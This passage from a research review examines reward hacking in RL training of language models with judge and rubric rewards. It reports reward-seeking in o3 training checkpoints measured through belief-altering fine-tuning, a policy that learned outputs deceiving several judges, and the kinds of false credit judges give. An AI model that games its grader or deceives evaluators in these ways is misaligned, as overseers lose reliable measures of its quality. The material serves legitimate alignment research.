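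Dropping the penalty may matter less than it seems. Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs had no penalty. When they compared penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but if it holds, removing the penalty doesn't make a grader easier to exploit at a given distance.

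Without a KL penalty, the policy keeps moving away from its starting point for as long as training continues. In Gao and colleagues' runs without one, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training roughly quadrupled the divergence. The developer then has to decide when to stop, which requires some measure of quality other than the reward. Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

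Yang and colleagues' 600 steps also amount to only about 1.3 passes through the prompts. For the science set, with 16 answers per prompt, that is roughly 600,000 answers, while Stiennon and colleagues' main runs in 2020 used a million. By number of answers, at least, rubric training gives the model no more chances to find weaknesses in the reward than the early method did.

However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even a small difference in reward can produce a large advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 answers meet all 30 equally weighted criteria and the last one misses a single criterion. Its reward is 29/30, but its advantage is −3.9, the same as if it had met none of the criteria. A policy that gets 98% of the available reward can therefore still receive strong updates over minor criteria, including ones the judge has misread. This may help explain why the gold scores in medicine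 and science kept falling when there was little reward left to gain.

### Policies that reason about the grader

An early policy could exploit a reward model without representing it, because training made answers that happened to score too well more common. A policy that writes out its reasoning can also use that reasoning to predict what the grader is likely to reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models were.

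*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. This is difficult to detect because trying to satisfy the grader and trying to do the task well lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work. To separate the two, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts, numbering in the thousands. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences.

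They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from two points in a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Point in training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
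| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader shifted the earlier model's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later models were also more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party (the grader, the user or the leadership), and on short Python tasks the test identified that party each time.

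These results come from one company's coding run, and the grader in the invented documents was an automatic code grader. They may not generalise even to other models trained on verifiable rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after that kind of training, and did not find the effect. Neither study addresses whether rubric training produces it.

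Some theoretical work suggests how overoptimization could return. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation for the same purpose. The equation comes from evolutionary biology and relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In one simulation with GRPO, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers added a trait that tended to accompany quality but did not affect the reward. The trait still spread, closely matching the equation's predictions. If no action had the trait to begin with, training could not introduce it.

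With rubrics, reasoning about the judge could therefore spread even if no criterion rewards it. This could happen if the policy occasionally reasons that way at the start and the answers that follow score higher on average. Some models already reason this way. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit such reasoning, the o3 models wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

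The variety of rubrics might further encourage the habit of reasoning about the grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, so that even a rare tendency can become dominant if the tasks are varied enough. Asking "what would a grader look for here?" helps with every prompt, unlike a trick that satisfies one unusual criterion. But it would often help by making the answer better. A policy that correctly guesses that an answer about a feverish baby should say when to seek care has worked out what a good answer needs. Reasoning about the grader becomes harmful where the grader's scores don't match the quality of the answers.

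Reward-seeking isn't needed to explain the curves in medicine and science either. Yang and colleagues point out that criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a policy can earn credit for them with one standard template. Late in training, their policies produced repeated headings and placeholder lists, which they could have learned through ordinary trial and error.

### How much of the old law still applies?

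The same rise and fall still appears with the new graders, and it had already appeared with a different training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model, and found the pattern when GPT-4 judged the results. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well, so the data supported the general shape more than the particular formula.

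For rubric rewards, the formula remains untested, but it makes a prediction that would be simple to check. If x is the policy's distance d divided by its distance at the peak, the coefficients drop out:

gain / peak gain = x(1 − ln x)

If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, the medical run would have reached x = 2.5 by step 600 and kept only about a fifth of its best improvement. The science run, at x = 3, would have ended below its starting score. Checking this properly requires the KL divergence at each step, because it may grow differently under GRPO. Yang and colleagues plotted their scores only against steps.

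The finding that larger policies do not overoptimize sooner also has some support. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the gap between peak and late scores was widest for the 4-billion-parameter policy in both subjects, and did not steadily grow or shrink with policy size. But all three policies were small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Neither group tested a policy more capable than its judge.

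The most practical part of the old law was that a better reward model delays the peak in a predictable way. No equivalent rule exists for judges. Yang and colleagues used only one training judge, so we cannot tell from their runs whether a stronger one would have moved the peak from step 240 to, say, step 400 or prevented the decline altogether.

Reward-seeking would undermine a basic assumption of the law, that distance from the starting policy measures how hard training has pushed against the grader. Gao and colleagues noted that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little to this distance, measured as KL divergence. Trial and error seldom finds such a change early, but a policy that can work out what its grader will accept might. Limiting KL divergence would then protect much less against overoptimization.

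## Do judges that reason hold up better under training?

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Yang and colleagues' runs where gold scores declined, gave its verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that reasons might be harder to exploit, since reasoning tends to make judges more accurate on a fixed set of answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen3 models on a standard benchmark and found that they judged more accurately with reasoning than without it.

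Two controlled studies from 2026 trained policies with both reasoning and non-reasoning judges and got conflicting results. In March, Liu and colleagues reported that gold scores fell with non-reasoning judges but kept rising with most of their reasoning judges. Later that year, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reported that policies trained with judges that gave only an answer were usually better.

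### A gold judge that reasons

Liu and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, and they trained small Qwen3 judges on its output. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only to predict its scores, using about 164,000 graded answers. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, also learned to reproduce its written reasoning (distillation). The researchers then used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

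Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge, and none prevented reward hacking.

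With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the two scores rose together. The gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge still declined after their peak, but they peaked higher and declined less than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The judges' accuracy does not explain these results. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement:

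| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4 billion, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Fell |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still learned to exploit it. The gold judge had written a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller judge received these rubrics both during its own training and when grading the policies. The rubrics raised the smaller judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but added only two points afterwards. This result is discouraging for rubrics, though it covers only one way of using them. The judge gave a single score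 for the whole list, and the gold judge wrote the criteria from the prompt alone. Gunjal and colleagues got better policies when the rubric writer had a reference answer.

The last two rows show that reasoning alone was not enough for a judge to hold up under training. These judges wrote out their reasoning, but Liu and colleagues trained them only by rewarding scores close to the gold judge's, without including the gold judge's reasoning in the training.

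Longer reasoning also helped. The researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, then distilled each version into an 8-billion-parameter judge. Agreement was 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982, so the second roughly fivefold increase in length improved agreement less than the first. Policies trained with the 43-token judge hacked it most severely. Those trained with the 200-token judge did better but, on average, did not match those trained with the 982-token judge.

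However, the best-scoring policy had learned to write outputs that deceived the gold judge and other judges instead of doing the task. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. It scored 89.6 on the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, graded by GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. The judges' instructions already included warnings about outputs crafted to score well, and giving the gold judge stronger warnings did not help.

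The gold score had therefore stopped measuring quality by the end of that run. Liu and colleagues think the late surge probably marks when the policies learned a strategy that scored well. The slower gains before it may have been real improvements, but nobody graded those answers independently.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with judges that compare two answers. They trained two such judges, each with 8 billion parameters, and the gold score rose with the reasoning judge and fell with the non-reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8 and 86.2 on the two halves of Arena-Hard, almost matching OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 and 86.8, but it also achieved those scores by deceiving the grader. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores, so the researchers ran it on a small scale.

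### A gold judge that only answers

Raychev and colleagues studied short stories, which have no answer key. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which story got more votes. It made its predictions without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on those labels.

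The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, which rewarded them when their final verdict matched the gold judge's, regardless of their reasoning. In policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge picked one. The policy then learned from the choice through online DPO, which uses fresh pairs throughout training instead of a fixed set. Runs lasted about 460 steps.

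On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. In training, the order usually reversed. The researchers had the gold judge compare stories from different stages of every run and turned the results into Elo ratings. The table shows how far the best rating with an answer-only judge exceeded the best with a reasoning judge:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only advantage (Elo) | 95% interval |
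|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges won in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. At that gap, the gold judge would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. However, only five of the intervals exclude zero, and the intervals are too narrow. The researchers ran each setting once, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about the ratings of these particular stories but not how much the result would change if the policies were trained again.

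The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more, losing an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, the gold rating under the reasoning judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy kept rising.

Larger policies reached their peak sooner under a reasoning judge. With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between their two policy sizes, but they measured distance in KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy may move further with each step.

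Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training and trained a policy with each version. The judge was 59.7% accurate at the start, 71.5% after 200 steps, 79.2% after 250 and 82.3% after 300. The version from step 250 trained a stronger policy than the more accurate version from step 300. This reversal could be chance, since each version trained only one policy, but it suggests that the judge with the best test score may not be the best one to train with.

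Writing with a high gold rating could also be repetitive. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line.

### Why an accurate judge can train a worse policy

A test on fixed data measures how often a judge is wrong, but the effect on training depends on which errors it makes. Suppose that 4% of the pairs in a test include one story that ends with a famous quotation, and that this story is the worse one half the time. A judge that always picks the story with the quotation and gets every other pair right is 98% accurate. Another judge makes random mistakes on 15% of pairs. Random mistakes mostly slow a policy's learning, but training with the more accurate judge teaches the policy to end every story with a quotation.

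Raychev and colleagues derive a version of this for DPO. Let Δ measure how much further the policy has moved towards the better story of a pair than towards the worse one since the start of training. If the judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the loss changes by

β∇Δ

where β is DPO's penalty setting and ∇Δ is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to increase Δ. That direction differs from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy towards different places. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and did not measure these gradients in their runs.

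In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that wrote out reasons before choosing between answers and had nearly equal scores on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge more than twice its size, scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. Rewards rose steadily for both policies, but the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

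### Resemblance to the gold judge

The two studies differ in many ways, but the type of judge that won matches the type of gold judge in both:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answer only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Copied the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts |
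| Training of answer-only judges | Copied the gold judge's scores | Copied the gold judge's verdicts |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Better policies came from | Reasoning judges | Answer-only judges |

A policy trained against a judge learns to exploit that judge's errors. This raises the gold score if the gold judge makes the same errors and lowers it otherwise. A training judge could therefore appear to hold up well partly because the gold judge shares its errors.

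Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy fits this account. It learned its strategy by training against a judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning, and the strategy worked on the gold judge too. The effect of reasoning length also fits. The gold judge reasoned at high effort by default when grading policies, so the judge with the longest reasoning was also most like the gold judge.

The account also makes the two studies look less contradictory. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges failed when they learned from scores alone, and Raychev and colleagues' trained reasoning judges, which all learned from verdicts alone, also did poorly. Raychev and colleagues could not have trained their judges to copy the gold judge's reasoning, because it wrote none. They did try distilling the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B into a 4-billion-parameter judge, but it was only 64.7% accurate, compared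 with 83.2% for GRPO.

Other results don't fit so well. Liu and colleagues' smallest reasoning judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning, yet the policies trained against it declined, so a judge also needs some ability. The deceptive outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training the judges. This suggests that the weakness is common to many language models rather than passed on through distillation. Perhaps the non-reasoning judges had cruder faults, which policies found first, and the tricks that exploited them did not work on other judges. If so, the reasoning judges were harder to exploit, and only a trick good enough to fool strong judges could beat them.

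Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with 4-billion-parameter judges that nobody had fine-tuned for grading. The reasoning judge's policy peaked at 542 and the answer-only judge's at 476, even though the gold judge did not reason. Matching the gold judge's format therefore doesn't decide the result on its own. But the reasoning judge's policy scored 414 only ten steps before its peak, so the 66-point lead may be noise.

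In the closest thing to a direct test, Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the best-rated checkpoints in two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Out of 40 pairs in each setting, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 17 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 when they had 14 billion. The total, 42 of 80, is too close to half to tell which kind of judge trained the better policy.

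The check does suggest that the advantage may be smaller than the gold judge measured. The gold judge's gaps in these settings were 135 and 269 points. If Qwen3-235B had found the same gaps, it would have chosen the answer-only stories about 60 times out of 80. Even at the low end of the gold judge's intervals, the expected number is about 50, roughly the most that the check's margin of error allows. Qwen3-235B may be a noisier judge, since it saw each pair in only one order and followed different instructions. But the gap would also shrink with an outside judge if resemblance to the gold judge had inflated it.

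Raychev and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from when stories become unlike anything in the judges' training data. Their gold judge and answer-only judges came from the same model family and gave verdicts in the same way, so they might revert to the same preferences. The researchers propose comparing the gold judge with its original version on ordinary stories and on stories from early and late in policy training, but they have not done so.

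### Sound reasons

Another explanation is that a reasoning judge holds up when its reasons are good, whoever they come from. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two judges to choose between answers. They rewarded one for reaching the right verdict and the other for reaching it with reasons that matched those of human annotators.

A judge rewarded for its verdicts alone learned to pick the right answer on the training data as well as one rewarded for both its verdicts and its reasons, but its reasoning got worse. Before training, the judge's reasons covered 25% of the points that people had made. This fell to 21% with rewards for verdicts alone and rose to 37% with rewards for both. Training on verdicts alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. That judge seems to have learned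 to pick a winner first and justify the choice afterwards.

If that happens generally, it would explain why reasoning judges trained on verdicts did badly in both of the main studies, because their reasoning would have done little to check the answer. It would also explain why a judge could become more accurate but less useful for training a policy between steps 250 and 300 of its own training.

Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each judge. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the policy whose judge had learned from human reasons scored 69.1, and the other scored 62.0. On the hard prompts, they scored 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error. The judge's resemblance to the final grader is less likely to explain the difference here, because the better judge had learned its reasons from people. But Liu and colleagues' policies deceived GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark,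 so a higher score is weak evidence of better writing.

Lai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their two equally accurate judges. They had Gemini 3 Pro check whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. Depending on the benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 20% to 40%. Across all the judges they used for training, the policies' average performance had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judges' accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned.

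These correlations rest on about seven judges, and the collapse under RRM-32B accounts for much of the contrast between the two measures. Recalculated from the published scores of the other six judges, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Sound reasoning is still the better predictor, but accuracy also appears to have some predictive value.

The policies also improved on only one kind of test. The best policy scored higher on three conversation benchmarks graded by language models, rising from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard, for example. On math, science and code tests with checkable answers, it scored slightly lower than before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unsound judges can ruin a policy than that sound judges improve one.

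### Judges and graders still to try

Neither of the main studies had people grade the policies' answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from their deceptive policy, enough to find its strategy but not to compare the two kinds of judge. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge is based on Reddit votes for stories written by people, and a model that predicts those votes well may be unreliable on stories from a heavily trained policy.

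The reasoning judges were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters in one study and 14 billion in the other, whereas many rubric systems use a much larger general-purpose model without fine-tuning it to grade. Both studies did try Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without further training. In Liu and colleagues' study, it soon gave the policies trained against it higher scores, but the gold judge found little improvement. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the policy trained with it peaked at 542, compared with 803 for the policy trained with the fine-tuned version, but finished slightly ahead at step 460 because the other policy had declined so far. Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy with unaltered Qwen3 judges of several sizes in a side experiment outside creative writing, but they could not reconstruct the exact numbers behind its results. These findings are weak evidence about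 how a frontier model would perform as a judge, since it might make fewer mistakes or might share more of them with whichever gold judge checks its work.

Neither study tested the combination that matters most for rubric rewards, a reasoning judge that gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics only to judges that did not reason, and Raychev and colleagues used no rubrics during training. With separate verdicts, a fault in the judge's reasoning might affect only one criterion's share of the reward, or a policy might find a trick that works on every criterion at once.

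Regrading existing outputs could test the resemblance explanation without training any new policies. A reasoning model from another family could regrade Raychev and colleagues' stories, and an answer-only judge could regrade Liu and colleagues' answers. If the winners changed with the grader, resemblance would explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing a gold judge from a different model family than their training judge, but they never trained a policy with a judge that reasons.

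## What do models exploit in a rubric reward, the judge or the rubric?

A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without writing better answers. The judge can mistakenly give it credit for criteria its answers don't meet, or its answers can meet the criteria while getting worse in some way the rubric doesn't measure. Researchers can separate the two by changing one part of the reward at a time. If better judges apply the same rubric to the same answers and don't give the credit, the training judge was probably wrong. If those better judges prefer one answer with the rubric and another without it, the problem is in the rubric.

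Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with a small KL penalty, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with model-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, with all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers but was not used in training. The table compares the two judges with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model. False credit is the share of all verdicts where the judge marked "met" and the panel's majority disagreed.

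| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: false credit | Science: agreement | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The stronger judge is a reasoning model that grades each criterion separately, a combination that neither Liu et al. nor Raychev et al. tested. But it is also generally more capable than GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

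### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the policies answered a fixed set of 300 test prompts in their subject. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one check but had not credited at the check before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

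Suppose an answer about the feverish baby newly earns 5 points for saying to seek care now and 2 points for listing signs of dehydration. If the whole panel rejects only the 5-point credit, the exploitation rate is 5/7, or 71%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward rose sharply, but the panel's reward for the same answers rose much less and levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rate stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, and the two rewards moved together.

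Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits grew during training, which the rising rate alone does not show. If a policy kept picking up 39 false credits at every check while its real gains fell from 61 to 21, the rate would also go from 39% to 65%. The rate rose for larger policies too. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started near 39% under GPT-4o-mini and climbed about 25 points, although they earned more from the panel than the smaller policy did.

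Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria were written by clinicians, give some outside confirmation. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b peaked at 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

Some of the 15–21% exploitation rates under the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, may come from a strict panel rather than a lenient judge. The researchers call the rate a lower bound because a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. But on a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel did. Its macro-F1 was 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, compared with 80.5 and 80.3 for the panel's unanimous rejections. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 76.3 and 74.5.

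### The same mistakes in every run

For each of 53,447 false credits, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of mistake. The examples here are invented:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks how and when to take the temperature, and the answer explains only how |
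| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to seek care now, and the answer says only that fevers can be serious |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning against aspirin, and the answer says to be careful with medicines |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter when describing the mistakes, then had another model sort the descriptions into fixed categories.

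The first kind of mistake is also hard to attribute to the judge or the rubric alone. In almost a third of all cases, a criterion had two requirements and the judge checked only one. A rubric writer could have split that criterion in two. The grading instructions told judges to require every part of a criterion, but not every example after words like "such as" or "including", and it is not always clear whether a list contains required parts or examples.

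*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this kind of work for recording judges' failures without explaining their causes. Its researchers plant known biases in a judge to study how each one leads to reward hacking. They examine exploits such as flattery and self-praise, which a list of misread criteria could easily miss.

### A warning sign inside the policy

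Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They then computed how probable each answer was under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

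If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

Answers written with the rubric are a good target, at least by the rubric's own standard. The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the available reward when it could see the medical criteria and 25% when it could not. No trained policy came close to 75% without seeing the criteria.

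In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the end, so it was no guide to when to stop. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training. But using the gap to decide when to stop would have helped only slightly in these runs. Across three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

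### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A better judge did not solve the second problem. After the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The self-internalization gap did not reveal this, because it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, and it was still closing late in this run.

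Without the rubric, the panel rated each quality from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics focused too much on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, many of which a stock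 sentence can satisfy.

This imbalance is hard to avoid. A doctor can list ten facts that an answer about fever should contain, but can't list every way the answer could mislead a parent.

The answers may have been rated lower for factual correctness only because they said more. The judges' instructions based this rating on the number of errors, with the lowest mark for five or more. As the policy met more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. The extra false claims are still bad for a parent who acts on one of them.

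The instructions also warned that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. So these judges had criteria of their own, and the choice of criteria can greatly affect the result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts with different rewards. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, GPT-5.4 preferred the ordinary rubric policy to the untrained model only 3.1% of the time, a more extreme version of the same reversal. But one of the other policies won 20.7% of the time under those instructions and 88.6% under a different set. Ryu and colleagues left the ordinary rubric policy out of the second comparison, so it might have done much better there too.

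The preference for the untrained model was weaker on HealthBench's prompts. Leaving out ties, the panel chose it on 407 of 718 (57%), and the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. This difference more likely comes from the prompts than from HealthBench's criteria, because the policy did not train on those criteria and the judges giving these ratings did not see them. Mahmoud and colleagues instead link it to the criteria being more balanced, with 22.5% by weight concerning things to avoid.

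Improving the training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating from GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the judge in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. The researchers ran each setting once, and they call their evidence about presence-based criteria correlational.

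### Does the sum cause the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it to additive aggregation. When the reward was a plain sum, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy's coverage (its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the consensus score fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

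In retrained 4-billion-parameter models, the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. No checkpoint after the start of training would have kept the original score. By contrast, quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments improved before it declined, so stopping at the right moment preserved a gain.

The size of the fall depends on the grader. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave these scores, but only 8.2 points with a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades agree with physicians' grades almost as well as physicians' grades agree with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on HealthBench's measure).

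The researchers use the prompt about a baby's fever to illustrate how easy criteria make up for failing a hard one. The trained policy answered with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required a clear referral that the surrounding text did not obscure. In the invented fever rubric, an answer loses 5 points for leaving out the advice to seek care but gains 6 for its sections on thermometers, dehydration and aspirin. A policy can add those sections to almost any answer about fever, but it needs judgement to decide how urgent a case is.

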